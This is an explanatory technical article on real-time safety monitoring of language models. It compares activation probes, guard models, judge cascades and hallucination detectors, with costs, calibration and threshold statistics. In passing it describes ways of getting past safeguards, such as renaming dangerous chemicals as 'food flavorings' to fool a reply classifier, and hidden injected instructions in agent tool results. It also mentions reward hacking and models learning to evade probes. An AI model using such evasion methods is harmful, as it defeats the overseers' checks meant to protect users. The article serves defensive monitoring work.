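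This method produces a probe that imitates the guard with less compute but is likely to copy its mistakes. The probe would probably let the ibuprofen reply through, just as Qwen3Guard would.

During generation, the server passes each new token's activations to the probe, updates a running score and stops the model when the score meets the alarm condition. The operator can end the response there or replace it with a rewritten one. The main experiments evaluated stopping but not rewritten replies.

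In tests by Shu and colleagues, the monitor's F1 score was 0.899 on their own Chinese safety data, 0.792 on CSSBench (Chinese prompts designed to get past safeguards), and 0.750 on BeaverTails (an English dataset). These scores measure agreement with Qwen3Guard. They are also the best results from about 20,000 combinations of settings tried on each benchmark, so the monitor would probably do somewhat worse on new conversations.

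On the team's own data, the monitor stopped about 92% of unsafe responses within the first fifth of their tokens. Most of the remaining 8% used disguised wording, such as words swapped for others that sound alike, and their unsafe content became clear only near the end.

The activations of the first tokens also carry information about the prompt, so the probe may raise such early alarms partly because it detects a harmful request. That would help when someone asks for bomb-making instructions, but not with the ibuprofen reply, which answers a harmless question.

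Human labels are a better basis than the guard's for counting false stops. Shu and colleagues tested the probe on human-labelled BeaverTails responses, 500 safe and 500 unsafe. At its default threshold, it caught 35% of the unsafe responses and 93% of its alarms were correct, which implies about 13 false stops among the 500 safe responses. With a threshold chosen to maximise F1, it caught 79% and 80% of its alarms were correct. That implies about 99 false stops, or one safe response in five, which would make a chatbot very frustrating to use. Two versions of Qwen3Guard did better on the same responses, with F1 scores of about 0.85 compared with the probe's 0.795.

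The probe does not have to check every token. Checking every second token changed F1 by less than one point on each benchmark and roughly halved the false alarms on two of them, perhaps because it skipped some stray high scores. Checking every fifth token lowered F1 by 2 to 6 points. The monitor caught only 19–27% of unsafe responses when it checked every 100th token, because unsafe passages were typically 10 to 100 tokens long and many fell entirely between checks.

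### Flagging invented names and dates

Some errors have a precise location. If a chatbot invents a court case, a monitor can flag only the tokens in the case's name. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues built probes for this task in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025). They limited the task to what they call entities, such as names, dates and citations, because a monitor can assess an entity as soon as it appears, whereas a claim often isn't complete until the end of the sentence.

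The researchers had several open models write long, detailed answers on subjects from biology to landmark court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each entity and labelled it as supported or not. If it found too little information, it counted the entity as invented, so a real but obscure person could be mislabelled. A human's labels for 50 entities matched Claude's in 84% of cases. In another check, the team planted 904 errors in passages from Wikipedia. Claude found 80.6% of them, but it also labelled 15.8% of the unchanged entities as false. The researchers used the same kind of labels for training and testing, so the measured error rates are uncertain.

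An entity usually spans several tokens, and the error may be in only one of them, such as the final digits in "born in 2002". Obeso and colleagues therefore give each entity the highest score of any of its tokens. Training requires a high score on at least one token of an invented entity and low scores on every token of a real one. Taking the maximum over an entity causes fewer false alarms than taking it over a whole text, because an entity is only a few tokens long.

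On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.714 for semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. At a threshold that flagged 10% of real entities, the probe caught 65% of the invented ones. Adding small trainable components to the language model raised this to 72%, but these components can also change what the model writes. The results were almost the same on medical questions, which the training data did not include. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a small neural network detects invented entities significantly better than a linear probe.

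As in the study of Gemini, probes trained only on short examples did worse on long ones. Probes trained on short trivia answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers. When Obeso and colleagues ran one model's answers through another model and its probe, the AUROC usually fell by only 0.02 to 0.04. That is encouraging for outside auditors, who may have only an open model to work with. It also suggests that these probes mostly detect signs that a statement is false, rather than an internal sign that the model writing it was guessing.

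A 10% false positive rate per entity adds up over a long answer. If a reply contains 20 correct names and dates, and errors are independent, the chance that the probe wrongly flags at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. A reader might tolerate an unnecessary highlight on one name, but the same mistake does much more harm if it stops the whole reply.

Obeso and colleagues also tested stopping generation early on short factual questions. Without a monitor, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. With the monitor, it stopped as soon as any token's score crossed the threshold and replied "I don't know" instead. The remaining answers were more reliable, but meaningfully reducing the number of wrong answers also removed about half of the correct ones. The team concludes that the method is not yet practical where users expect both accuracy and helpfulness.

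These probes would probably not catch the painkiller mistake. Ibuprofen is a real drug and the dose is ordinary, so the reply contains nothing invented. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for other errors that wrongly connect real things.

### Deciding early or late

Suppose the chatbot begins its reply to the woman with kidney disease with "Ibuprofen is a common choice for back pain". The sentence might continue with "but you should avoid it because of your kidneys" or "so take one tablet now", and a monitor cannot yet reliably predict which. Stopping the reply at this point may cut off a correct warning, but if the monitor waits for the end of the sentence, the user may already have read the dangerous version.

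The choice of rule affects this delay. In the reply with 20 unsafe tokens and a threshold of 0.5, the maximum raises an alarm at the first unsafe token, the exponential moving average at the second, and the rolling mean at the sixth. The plain mean never reaches the threshold. Attention weighting crosses it at the twelfth unsafe token, peaks at 0.62, then falls to 0.48 as harmless tokens follow. A live monitor using attention weighting would therefore have stopped the reply, but scoring the finished reply with the same rule would raise no alarm. In general, rules that require several high scores raise fewer false alarms but let more harmful text through first.

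A monitor also needs training on unfinished text. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, point out that some systems apply guards trained on complete responses to partial ones, which makes the guards less accurate. They built a dataset of 29,000 prompts and responses with token-level labels to train a monitor that runs alongside the model as it writes. *PlugGuard* instead reads the model's internal states, and is trained to keep its risk scores consistent with a policy of stopping as soon as harm appears. It reports an F1 gain of 22.8% over earlier streaming guards on each protected model's own responses.

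StreamGuard, the system in *Predict, Don't React*, forecasts how harmful the rest of a response is likely to be. This could alert the operator earlier, but even a perfect forecaster can't always know how a response will end, because the program draws each token at random. The end of the ibuprofen sentence may still be undecided after eight words. If the model would add the warning in 70% of cases, the best possible forecast is a 30% risk, and the operator still has to decide whether that is enough to stop the reply.

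The operator can also hold back the newest tokens until the monitor has had time to react. In the worked example, a six-token delay would let the rolling mean catch the dangerous passage before any of it appeared on the screen. The default settings that Shu and colleagues recommend would need a longer delay. With those settings, the monitor checks every second token and raises an alarm only after 20 high readings, which takes about 40 tokens if each check counts once. At 50 tokens a second, this would delay the text by 0.8 seconds.

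## Cost, delay and two-stage monitoring in deployed systems

Whether a user notices a delay of 0.8 seconds depends on where in the reply it falls. Engineers measure a chatbot's speed with two numbers. Time to first token is the wait between sending a message and seeing the reply begin, which the model spends mostly on processing the prompt. Time per token is the gap between one token and the next. If these were, hypothetically, half a second and 20 milliseconds, a 300-token reply would take about 6.5 seconds.

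Holding back 40 tokens increases the wait for the first word from 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. The text then appears at its usual speed, 40 tokens behind the model. When the model finishes, the operator can release the last 40 tokens at once. If the monitor keeps up, the user gets the complete reply about as soon as without monitoring.

A probe's calculation is short enough to run on each token as the language model writes it. A guard model takes longer, so it makes more sense to give it tokens in batches. Suppose the language model writes 25 tokens in 500 milliseconds and the guard checks each batch of 25 in 100 milliseconds. The guard then always finishes a batch before the next one is ready. The first token of each batch is delayed by 580 milliseconds, because it waits 480 milliseconds for the other 24 tokens and 100 milliseconds for the check.

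The delay grows if checking a batch takes longer than writing it. If the model writes a batch in 500 milliseconds and the guard runs 700-millisecond checks one after another, the guard falls 200 milliseconds further behind with each batch. For a 300-token reply of 12 batches, the last check would finish 2.9 seconds after the model stopped writing.

### What each monitor costs

A guard that runs on its own processors may barely slow the reply but add a lot to the operator's bill. A common estimate is that a language model needs two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Anthropic's safeguards, uses this estimate to compare a small language model with a probe that reads every layer of a larger one. The probe needs about 377,000 operations per token (2 × 46 layers × 4,096 numbers per layer), while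 a small model with 4 billion parameters needs 8 billion.

The same estimate gives the added cost for a chatbot with 27 billion parameters, which itself needs 54 billion operations per token:

| Monitor | Operations per token | Added computation |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on all layers | 377,000 | 0.0007% |
| Guard with 4 billion parameters | 8 billion | 15% |
| Judge with 27 billion parameters | 54 billion | 100% |

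These figures leave out the extra computation that attention requires in long conversations. A judge that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict also uses more computation than the table shows.

A guard that checks a reply in batches can need far more computation if it reprocesses all the text from the beginning each time. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens and a reply of 300, twelve evenly spaced checks would process 13,950 tokens instead of 1,300. Prompt caching avoids this repetition by storing the guard's intermediate results for the text it has already processed. Cunningham and colleagues use it to check replies in batches without much extra computation.

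Small differences in cost per token matter because there are so many tokens. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) mentions an Anthropic investigation of security incidents that covered 481 million transcripts. If each transcript had 2,000 tokens, the total would be nearly a trillion. Goodfire calls a second language model too slow and expensive for monitoring on this scale, but it has an interest in saying so because it sells an alternative. Some operators could afford to add 15% to their bill, but doubling it to judge mostly harmless conversations is much harder to justify.

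### Sending only the doubtful cases to a judge

An operator can get some of the benefit of a large judge at much lower cost with a cascade, in which a probe scores everything and a language model reads only selected cases. Kramár and colleagues built one for prompts to Gemini using two thresholds:

- If the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold, the system accepts the prompt.
- If the score is at or above the upper threshold, the system raises an alarm.
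- If the score lies between them, a language model decides.

With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.9, for instance, the system would accept a prompt that scores 0.05, flag one that scores 0.95 and ask the language model about one that scores 0.6. Moving the thresholds closer together saves money by sending fewer cases to the language model. The average cost per case is

cost = probe cost + *r* × judge cost

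where *r* is the share of cases that go to the judge. Suppose a judge costs one cent per case and a probe costs a ten-thousandth of that, in line with the ratio of more than 10,000 that Kramár and colleagues report. Judging a million cases would cost $10,000. If the probe refers 8% of them, the cascade costs $1 for the probe and $800 for the judge. At 2%, the total is $201. The share of referrals determines nearly the whole bill, and an even cheaper probe would save almost nothing.

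This calculation holds only if referred conversations are as long as the others. If the 2% that reach the judge are five times as long as the average conversation, they contain 10% of all tokens, and the bill rises to about $1,000. Operators should therefore count referred tokens as well as referred conversations.

In the Gemini tests, a cascade of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. By the formula above, it sent about 2% of prompts to Flash. Kramár and colleagues describe another setting that sends 8% of prompts to Flash and has a lower error than any probe or language model on its own. By the same formula, it would cost about one-twelfth as much as running Flash on every prompt. The error bars are wide, so part of the advantage over Flash may be due to chance.

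A cascade that sends the judge only the cases the probe is unsure about can make fewer errors than the judge alone, because the judge gets some cases wrong that are easy for the probe. Suppose the probe is confident about 90% of cases and wrong on 0.5% of those, while the judge would be wrong on 1% of them. On the remaining 10%, the judge is wrong 11% of the time. The judge alone makes errors in 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2% of all cases. The cascade makes errors in 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 11% = 1.55%.

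The judge can correct the probe's mistakes only on cases it receives. If the probe gives 5% of unsafe cases a score below the lower threshold, the cascade can detect at most 95% of unsafe cases, even with a perfect judge. A probe trained on cyberattacks would probably give the ibuprofen conversation a low score, so the judge would never receive it. To catch mistakes in medical advice, the operator needs a probe that also covers that subject, or another way to send medical conversations to the judge.

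A cascade also distributes delay unevenly. If a judge delays 2% of replies by two seconds, the average delay is 0.04 seconds, but the affected users wait the full two seconds. Many of them will have asked legitimate questions that resemble harmful ones.

### Anthropic's cascade for weapons-related requests

Anthropic reached a similar design after trying several that were more expensive. Its Constitutional Classifiers are language models trained on synthetic examples to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a written set of rules about what to allow and block.

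An earlier system used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the reply. Attackers got around it by having the model use harmless names, such as "food flavorings", for dangerous chemicals, so that the reply looked innocent to the second classifier, which had not seen the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues replaced both with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt first and then checks the reply in batches together with the prompt.

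The exchange classifier needed 50% more computation than the pair, because it used a larger model to check replies. To reduce this, the team had a language model about a third of the size screen all traffic and pass roughly 10% to a larger classifier. Total computation fell by a factor of 5.4, but a newer and more efficient large classifier accounted for a threefold reduction on its own. The small model used about 77% of the remaining computation, because it processed all traffic.

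The final system replaces that small model with a probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model it protects. The probe reads all layers, since versions with fewer layers performed worse, and scores each token during generation. If the score exceeds a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, reads the exchange. The system then combines the two results:

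final total = 0.55 × probe total + 0.45 × classifier total

Each total is the number before the sigmoid function turns it into a score. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the final total is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, which corresponds to a score of 0.44. Here the classifier's evidence that the exchange is harmless outweighs the probe's evidence of harm. In the Gemini cascade, by contrast, the language model's output replaces the probe's. Anthropic keeps both outputs because the mistakes of a probe and a text classifier overlapped less than those of two text classifiers.

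The Gemini cascade can also raise an alarm from a very high probe score alone, whereas Anthropic's sends every high score to the classifier. Anthropic's approach uses more compute, but the classifier can correct the probe's most confident false alarms.

The paper compares the four designs on computation, with the earlier pair of classifiers set to 100, and on the share of real traffic that each would refuse:

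| System | Relative computation | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small language model, then larger classifier | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier combined with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues report the drop from 150 to 3.5 as a 40-fold reduction. Part of this comes from the newer classifier, and without that threefold gain the reduction would be about 14-fold. This is consistent with the probe referring about 5.5% of traffic, since running a classifier on only that share can reduce the total by at most a factor of 18.

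Relative figures do not show how much the system adds to the cost of running the chatbot. The first published version of Constitutional Classifiers added 23%. If the separate classifiers in the table add about the same, the final system would add around 0.8%.

The 0.05% refusal rate was measured in a shadow deployment from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, in which the system scored real traffic without affecting users. In a million exchanges, it would send about 55,000 to the classifier and refuse about 500, so more than 99% of the exchanges the probe flagged would be allowed. Refusing all 55,000 would be unacceptable in a popular chatbot, but the operator can easily afford to run the classifier on them.

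Cunningham and colleagues contrast the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with 0.38% for the first published version. The improvement looks smaller in the table, where the separate classifiers refused only 0.073%, and both the exchange classifier and the cascade without a probe refused less than the final system. The probe saved much computation but slightly increased refusals. None of these figures is a false positive rate, because some of the refused exchanges may have been genuine attempts to get help with weapons.

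### Training the probe for unfinished replies

Anthropic's probe has to score replies before they are complete, but each training label covers a whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless sentences and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. Ordinary training would pull the probe towards a score of 0.5 on the shared beginning, because that text is labelled "unsafe" in one exchange and "safe" in the other.

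Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting the positions in a reply unequally. Position *t* gets the weight

*wₜ* = exp(*zₜ*/*τ*) / Σ exp(*zⱼ*/*τ*)

where *zₜ* is the mean of the probe's totals over the latest 16 tokens, and the sum covers every position *j* with a full 16-token window. The constant *τ*, which they set to 1, controls how strongly training concentrates on the highest totals.

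For a reply with three positions and probe scores of −3, −3 and 2, the last position gets 98.7% of the weight. The training error at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the probe gave the correct label. If the label is "unsafe", the weighted error is 0.17, compared with 2.07 for a plain average, so training does little to raise the probe's scores for the harmless beginning. If the label is "safe", the weighted error is 2.10, compared with 0.74. The weighting therefore penalizes a confident false alarm heavily, which matters because a single alarm can block the rest of a reply.

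In live use, the system replaces the 16-token mean with an exponential moving average, so the server needs to store one number per conversation between tokens instead of the latest 16 scores.

Kramár and colleagues say that their findings informed the deployment of probes in publicly used versions of Google's Gemini. Booth, in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, reports that Anthropic already uses probes to flag potential trouble before an answer reaches the user. Both companies' published systems look for users who want help with something dangerous. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) points out that neither system addresses the problem of models learning to evade the probe during training.

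### Spending more computation inside the probe

*Beyond Linear Probes* describes a monitor that uses more compute on difficult cases without calling a second language model. The monitor is a polynomial that starts with a linear probe's weighted sum of activations and adds terms in stages, first for products of two activations, then for products of three, and so on. After each term, it turns the running total into a score and stops if the score is close enough to 0 or 1.

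Suppose the monitor stops when the score is 0.1 or below, or 0.9 or above. A prompt with a weighted sum of −3 scores 0.05, so the monitor accepts it after the first step. Another prompt has a weighted sum of 0.4 and scores 0.60, which is too uncertain, so the monitor continues. If the products of two activations add 2.1, the sum rises to 2.5 and the score to 0.92, and the monitor raises an alarm. If a prompt's score is still between 0.1 and 0.9 after every term is added, the monitor uses the final score.

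Giving every pair of activations its own weight would require about 8.4 million weights for a list of 4,096 numbers. The monitor instead computes a limited number of weighted sums and raises them to a power. The term for products of *k* activations is

*λ₁*(*u₁·x*)ᵏ + … + *λ_R*(*u_R·x*)ᵏ

where each *u* is a list of weights and each *λ* is a single weight. Squaring a sum such as *x₁* + *x₂* produces the product *x₁x₂*, so the formula still captures how activations combine. With 64 sums, the term for pairs needs about 262,000 weights.

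The monitor can stop early because its terms are trained in order. The developer first trains the linear probe and fixes its weights, then trains the next term to improve on it, and so on. Every shortened version of the polynomial is therefore a working classifier, which would not be guaranteed if the developer trained only the complete polynomial.

Tests of the monitor used four language models with up to 30 billion parameters and WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts that includes many attempts to get past safeguards. The polynomial was up to 10% more accurate than a linear probe for some models and categories of harm. The version that stops early performed about as well as the full polynomial and used only slightly more parameters on average than the linear probe.

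That saving is small in absolute terms. Even four higher terms with 64 sums each would need only about 2 million operations, compared with billions per token for a small guard. The stronger reason to use a polynomial is that the operator doesn't have to train, run and maintain another language model. But later terms use the same activations as the linear probe. If those activations no longer contain the fact that the user has kidney disease, adding terms cannot recover it, whereas a judge can still find it in her first message.

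The tests also covered only prompts, and the monitor averages activations over all tokens before scoring them. An operator who used it on long replies would have to deal with the signal being diluted, which caused mean-pooled linear probes to miss attacks in long Gemini prompts.

### Who can run the audit

The company that runs a model can add any of these monitors, but a business that builds an app on someone else's model usually receives only text. If a pharmacy built the chatbot in the ibuprofen case on another company's model, it could have a guard or a judge check each reply, but it would need that company's cooperation to use a probe.

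An outside auditor could ask the operator to send the activations. For the 46-layer model in the cost example, at two bytes per number, the activations would take 377 kilobytes per token, or 113 megabytes for a 300-token reply. A probe on one layer would need only 2.5 megabytes for the same reply, but the operator might still refuse, because activations can reveal information about the conversation and the model.

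It would be more practical for the auditor to give the operator a probe and receive only its scores. The auditor would still need activations from the operator's model to train the probe, and would have to repeat the work when the operator replaced the model. She would also need a way to verify that the operator had run the probe on the right conversations and reported every score.

A business can run an open model itself or pay a hosting company to run it, and whoever controls the servers can read the model's activations. Goodfire used this kind of access to build probes for reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task without doing what its developers wanted. The company says these probes catch cases that a language model misses when it reads only the written reasoning.

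## Measuring whether the alarms can be trusted

A probe that catches cases other monitors miss may still be of little use if most of its alarms are false. Researchers usually summarize a monitor's quality with its AUROC, which covers every possible threshold, but an operator has to run the monitor at a single threshold.

Two monitors with the same AUROC can catch very different shares of unsafe responses when few false alarms are allowed. Suppose monitor A scores 5% of safe responses above every unsafe response and the other 95% below every unsafe response. Its AUROC is 0.95. Suppose monitor B scores 90% of unsafe responses above every safe response, and its scores for the other 10% are distributed like those for safe responses. Its AUROC is also 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. If the operator can accept false alarms on at most 1% of safe responses, monitor B catches at least 90% of the unsafe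 ones, while monitor A catches none.

### How many alarms are correct

Even a monitor like B can produce mostly false alarms, because unsafe responses are rare. Suppose a chatbot writes a million responses, of which one in 1,000 is unsafe, and a monitor detects 90% of those. It raises 900 correct alarms. The number of false alarms depends on what share of the 999,000 safe responses it flags:

| False positive rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
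|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47.4% |
| 0.01% | 900 | 100 | 90.0% |

In general, if a share *b* of responses is unsafe (the base rate), *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false positive rate, then

share of alarms that are correct = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

In many test sets, about half the responses are unsafe, which makes alarms look far more reliable than they would be in use. When Shu and colleagues tested their probe on such a set, 93% of its alarms were correct. At the same detection rate (35%) and false positive rate (about 2.6%), only about 1.3% of alarms would be correct in traffic where one response in 1,000 is unsafe.

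Whether 8% is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm, since false alarms are far more acceptable in the first stage of a cascade than in a monitor that blocks replies directly. The operator also has to know the base rate, which is only assumed here to be one in 1,000. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 responses would contain no unsafe ones about 37% of the time, so the operator would need to label many thousands to estimate it. Labelling only the responses that raised an alarm takes much less work, but the operator can't tell from those how many unsafe responses the monitor missed.

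### What a score of 0.9 means

A monitor is calibrated if its scores match how often responses are unsafe. For example, 90% of the responses that score 0.9 should be unsafe. A probe's score can look like a probability without being calibrated.

The base rate is again one reason. Suppose a developer trains a probe on equal numbers of safe and unsafe responses, and it is perfectly calibrated on them. A score of 0.9 is then nine times as common among unsafe responses as among safe ones. In traffic with one unsafe response for every 999 safe ones, the odds that a response with this score is unsafe are 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%. The developer can correct for this by subtracting ln(999), about 6.9, from the probe's total before the sigmoid function turns it into a score. The correction works only if she knows the base rate and the responses are otherwise like those in training.

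Monitors can also be overconfident. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) applies to guards. The tester groups verdicts by the monitor's confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a guard gives 60 verdicts with 95% confidence and gets 48 (80%) right, and gives another 40 with 70% confidence and gets 28 (70%) right. The gaps are 0.15 and 0, so the error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

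*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) measured this error for 13 guard models on seven datasets. Average error ranged from 0.088 for the paper's own guard to 0.258 for a small version of IBM's Granite Guardian. The largest Qwen3Guard was the best of the 13 at ranking unsafe cases above safe ones, but its average error was 0.138. Its error varied from 0.032 on one set of responses to 0.269 on one set of prompts, so good calibration on one kind of text is weak evidence of good calibration on another. The paper tested only guard models, so a probe would need its own test.

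They also found that a guard's verdict on a response can depend heavily on the prompt. They paired each of 250 safe responses with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. Qwen3Guard classified the same responses as unsafe 42 percentage points more often when the prompt was unsafe. The increase was 21 points for Llama Guard 3 and 6 points for their own guard. Verdicts barely changed for two guards that use separate instructions for judging prompts and responses. This kind of false alarm could block a good refusal because the request was unsafe.

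A well-calibrated monitor can still be useless. In the million-response example, a monitor that gave every response a score of 0.001 would be perfectly calibrated but would detect nothing. Dividing all of a good monitor's scores by ten would ruin its calibration but leave its AUROC unchanged, because the responses would still be ranked in the same order. An operator who only needs an alarm can use uncalibrated scores, as long as she knows the error rates at her threshold. Calibration matters when someone reads the score as a probability, for instance to weigh the risk of sending a reply against the downside of delaying it.

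### False alarms over many checks

A false positive rate also needs a unit. False alarms add up over the messages of a conversation just as they do over the tokens or names in one reply. For *n* independent checks with a false positive rate of *p*, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

which for *p* = 5% gives 23% over five checks, 40% over ten and 64% over twenty. To keep the total at 5% over ten checks, the operator would have to hold each check to about 0.5%.

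The woman with kidney disease has exchanged more than twenty messages with the chatbot. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of safe replies and its errors are independent, a user who receives twenty safe replies has about an 18% chance of seeing at least one false alarm. The errors may not be independent, because a conversation about kidney disease could trigger the same error repeatedly.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that when checks are not independent, the false positive rate per check gives only a wide range for the share of safe conversations that set off a false alarm. With ten checks at 5% each, that share could be anywhere from 5%, if the same conversations set off every false alarm, to 50%, if no conversation sets off more than one. More data on single checks cannot narrow this range, so the tester has to count alarms per reply, conversation, task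 or whatever other unit matters to the operator.

### How many safe cases it takes to certify a threshold

An operator who wants to promise a false positive rate of at most 5% needs evidence that her threshold achieves it. She can collect safe responses, score them, set the threshold at the highest score, and raise an alarm only for responses that score higher. If she collects very few responses, they might all happen to have low scores, and her threshold would be too low.

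Suppose exactly 5% of all safe responses score above some value *v*. Her threshold lets through too many false alarms only if it lies below *v*, which happens only if every response in her sample scored below *v*. Each one does so with probability 0.95, so for *m* independent responses the risk is 0.95ᵐ. To be 95% confident, she needs

0.95ᵐ ≤ 0.05, or *m* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) = 58.4

The minimum is therefore 59 safe responses. The same formula gives 29 for a 10% limit, 299 for a 1% limit and 2,995 for a 0.1% limit. In the million-response example, more than half of the alarms were false even at the 0.1% limit.

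The 59 responses must be independent, so 59 replies from a single conversation would not qualify. They must also come from the same kind of traffic as the responses the monitor will judge. The certificate covers only false alarms. If one safe response in the sample scores very high, the threshold may be so high that the monitor misses nearly every unsafe response. A larger sample helps because it lets the operator allow a few safe responses to score above the threshold. With 100 safe responses, Gao could set a threshold for the 5% limit at the second-highest score, and with 372, at the twelfth-highest.

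### Four tests at fixed false-alarm limits

Gao applied this method to probes in four settings, each with its own set of safe cases for choosing thresholds. Only one of them concerns how a chatbot will respond to a user:

- The first uses the high-stakes data of McKenzie and colleagues, and the probe judges the input.
- The second asks whether a small Llama model is about to refuse a request, before it has written anything.
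- The third, AgentDojo, tests an AI agent that uses tools and reads a result in which an attacker has hidden instructions. The probe predicts whether the agent will carry them out.
- The fourth, ST-WebAgentBench, has an agent work in customer-management software through a web browser. The probe predicts before each action whether the task will fail.

The table shows the probes that read only activations. AgentDojo appears twice because Gao tried one probe on the last token and another on the average over all tokens.

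| Setting | AUROC | Detection at 5% limit | Detection at 10% limit | Actual false alarms at 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | 0.945 | 50.0% | 64.6% | 2.0% |
| Refusals | 0.934 | 71.9% | 77.8% | 8.7% |
| AgentDojo, last token | 0.803 | 5.3% | 52.6% | 18.7% |
| AgentDojo, average | 0.922 (per attempt) | 0% | 10.5% | 0% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold | – |

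On high-stakes inputs, the probe with an AUROC of 0.945 missed half the cases it should have caught when false alarms were limited to 5% of safe cases. This was partly because only 69 safe cases were available for certification, so Gao had to set the threshold at the highest safe score. At that threshold, the probe flagged only 1% of safe test cases. More safe cases would have allowed a lower threshold and probably more detections.

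Adding the probe to a monitor that reads the text raised detection at the 5% limit from 38% to 64%. For refusals, it raised detection from 61% to 72%. Activations were therefore useful in both settings, even though, as Gao notes, the model computes them from the same text. But no monitor met the standard Gao had set in advance of 80% detection at both limits.

In AgentDojo, the probe that averaged over tokens reached an AUROC of 0.922 but detected none of the 38 unsafe cases at the 5% limit. The agent attempted each case up to ten times. The AUROC compares individual attempts, while detections and false alarms were counted per case. An alarm on any unsafe attempt made the case a detection, and an alarm on any safe attempt made it a false alarm. To keep false alarms down, the threshold had to be above the highest safe score in nearly every case, and no unsafe attempt scored above that threshold.

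At the 5% limit, a text monitor caught 36% of unsafe cases with one attempt per case, but only 5% with ten. These percentages are rough because they rest on 14 and 38 unsafe cases, respectively. The ten-attempt results also don't predict how the probe would do on a chatbot that answers once.

The last-token probe's threshold for the 10% limit on false alarms came from 100 safe cases, and the method gave 95% confidence that the true false-alarm rate was below 8.9%. In the test, the probe flagged 14 of 75 safe cases, or 18.7%. If both groups of cases came from the same source, a result this bad would occur less than 0.2% of the time, so the test cases almost certainly differed from those used to set the threshold. The 8.9% bound was mathematically correct, but it did not protect against a change in the data.

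False alarms can also be concentrated in one kind of task, which an overall rate doesn't show. At the 5% limit, AgentDojo's text monitor flagged two safe cases, or 2.7%. Both were tasks in the messaging program Slack, where it flagged 14.3% of safe cases.

Both agent tests were too small by Gao's own rules. AgentDojo had 38 unsafe cases, slightly fewer than the 40 the plan required, and even zero detections out of 38 would be compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 8%. ST-WebAgentBench had only 23 independent safe cases for choosing a threshold, fewer than the 29 needed for even a 10% limit, so Gao set none. Without a threshold the probe could not raise any alarms, so its lack of false alarms is not evidence in its favour. Together the tests show that a high AUROC can accompany poor detection, but not how often probes fail in practice.

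In another experiment on refusals, Gao trained a probe to perform well only at false positive rates up to 10%. Its AUROC was 0.918, below the original probe's 0.934, but at the 10% limit it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78% and raised fewer false alarms. A developer who chose between the probes by AUROC would have picked the worse alarm for that limit. Gao tried this after seeing the test results, and a version trained for the 5% limit did worse than the original, so the experiment illustrates that AUROC can conflict with performance at a given limit but does not establish a reliable way to improve that performance.

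### Setting a threshold by risk control

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to set thresholds for monitors that score a response repeatedly while a model writes it. The monitor raises an alarm the first time a score crosses the threshold. To choose the threshold, the operator takes finished responses with known labels and counts how many safe ones would have triggered an alarm at any point. Because the count covers whole responses, it already accounts for false alarms accumulating over many checks, even if the checks aren't independent.

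The method offers two kinds of guarantee. The weaker one limits the false positive rate on average over all the sets of responses the operator might have collected. If *k* of *n* safe responses trigger an alarm, the threshold is acceptable when

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ limit

With 100 safe responses and a 5% limit on false alarms, the threshold may flag four of the responses, because 5/101 is just under 5%. An operator who happens to draw an unrepresentative set could still have a false alarm rate above the limit. The stronger guarantee, which is the kind Gao's certificates provide, keeps the rate below the limit for, say, 95% of the possible sets. For 100 responses, Gao's calculation allows only one to score above the threshold. This gives the operator more confidence in the limit, but the higher threshold misses more unsafe responses.

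An operator can instead use the method to limit missed detections, accepting as many false alarms as that limit requires. Whichever kind of error the guarantee covers, the rate of the other depends on how well the scores separate safe from unsafe responses.

Schirmer and colleagues tested the method on solutions to maths problems and on harmful conversations, using scores from separate models that read the text. False alarms generally stayed within the chosen limits, but the detection rate depended on the source of the scores. It was close to 100% on a dataset of harmful replies when the scores came from a monitor trained on that dataset. It stayed below 80% when Llama Guard scored conversations in which people tried to provoke a model into bad behaviour. On wrong maths solutions, the alarm came about halfway through on average.

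Schirmer and colleagues also tested a signal that takes almost no extra computation. They used the probability the writing model gave to the least likely token in each step, treating a low value as a warning sign. With about 30% false alarms, this caught roughly half of the wrong solutions, whereas scores from a separate model trained to check mathematical steps caught more than 90%. The same procedure could use a probe's scores, but they did not test one.

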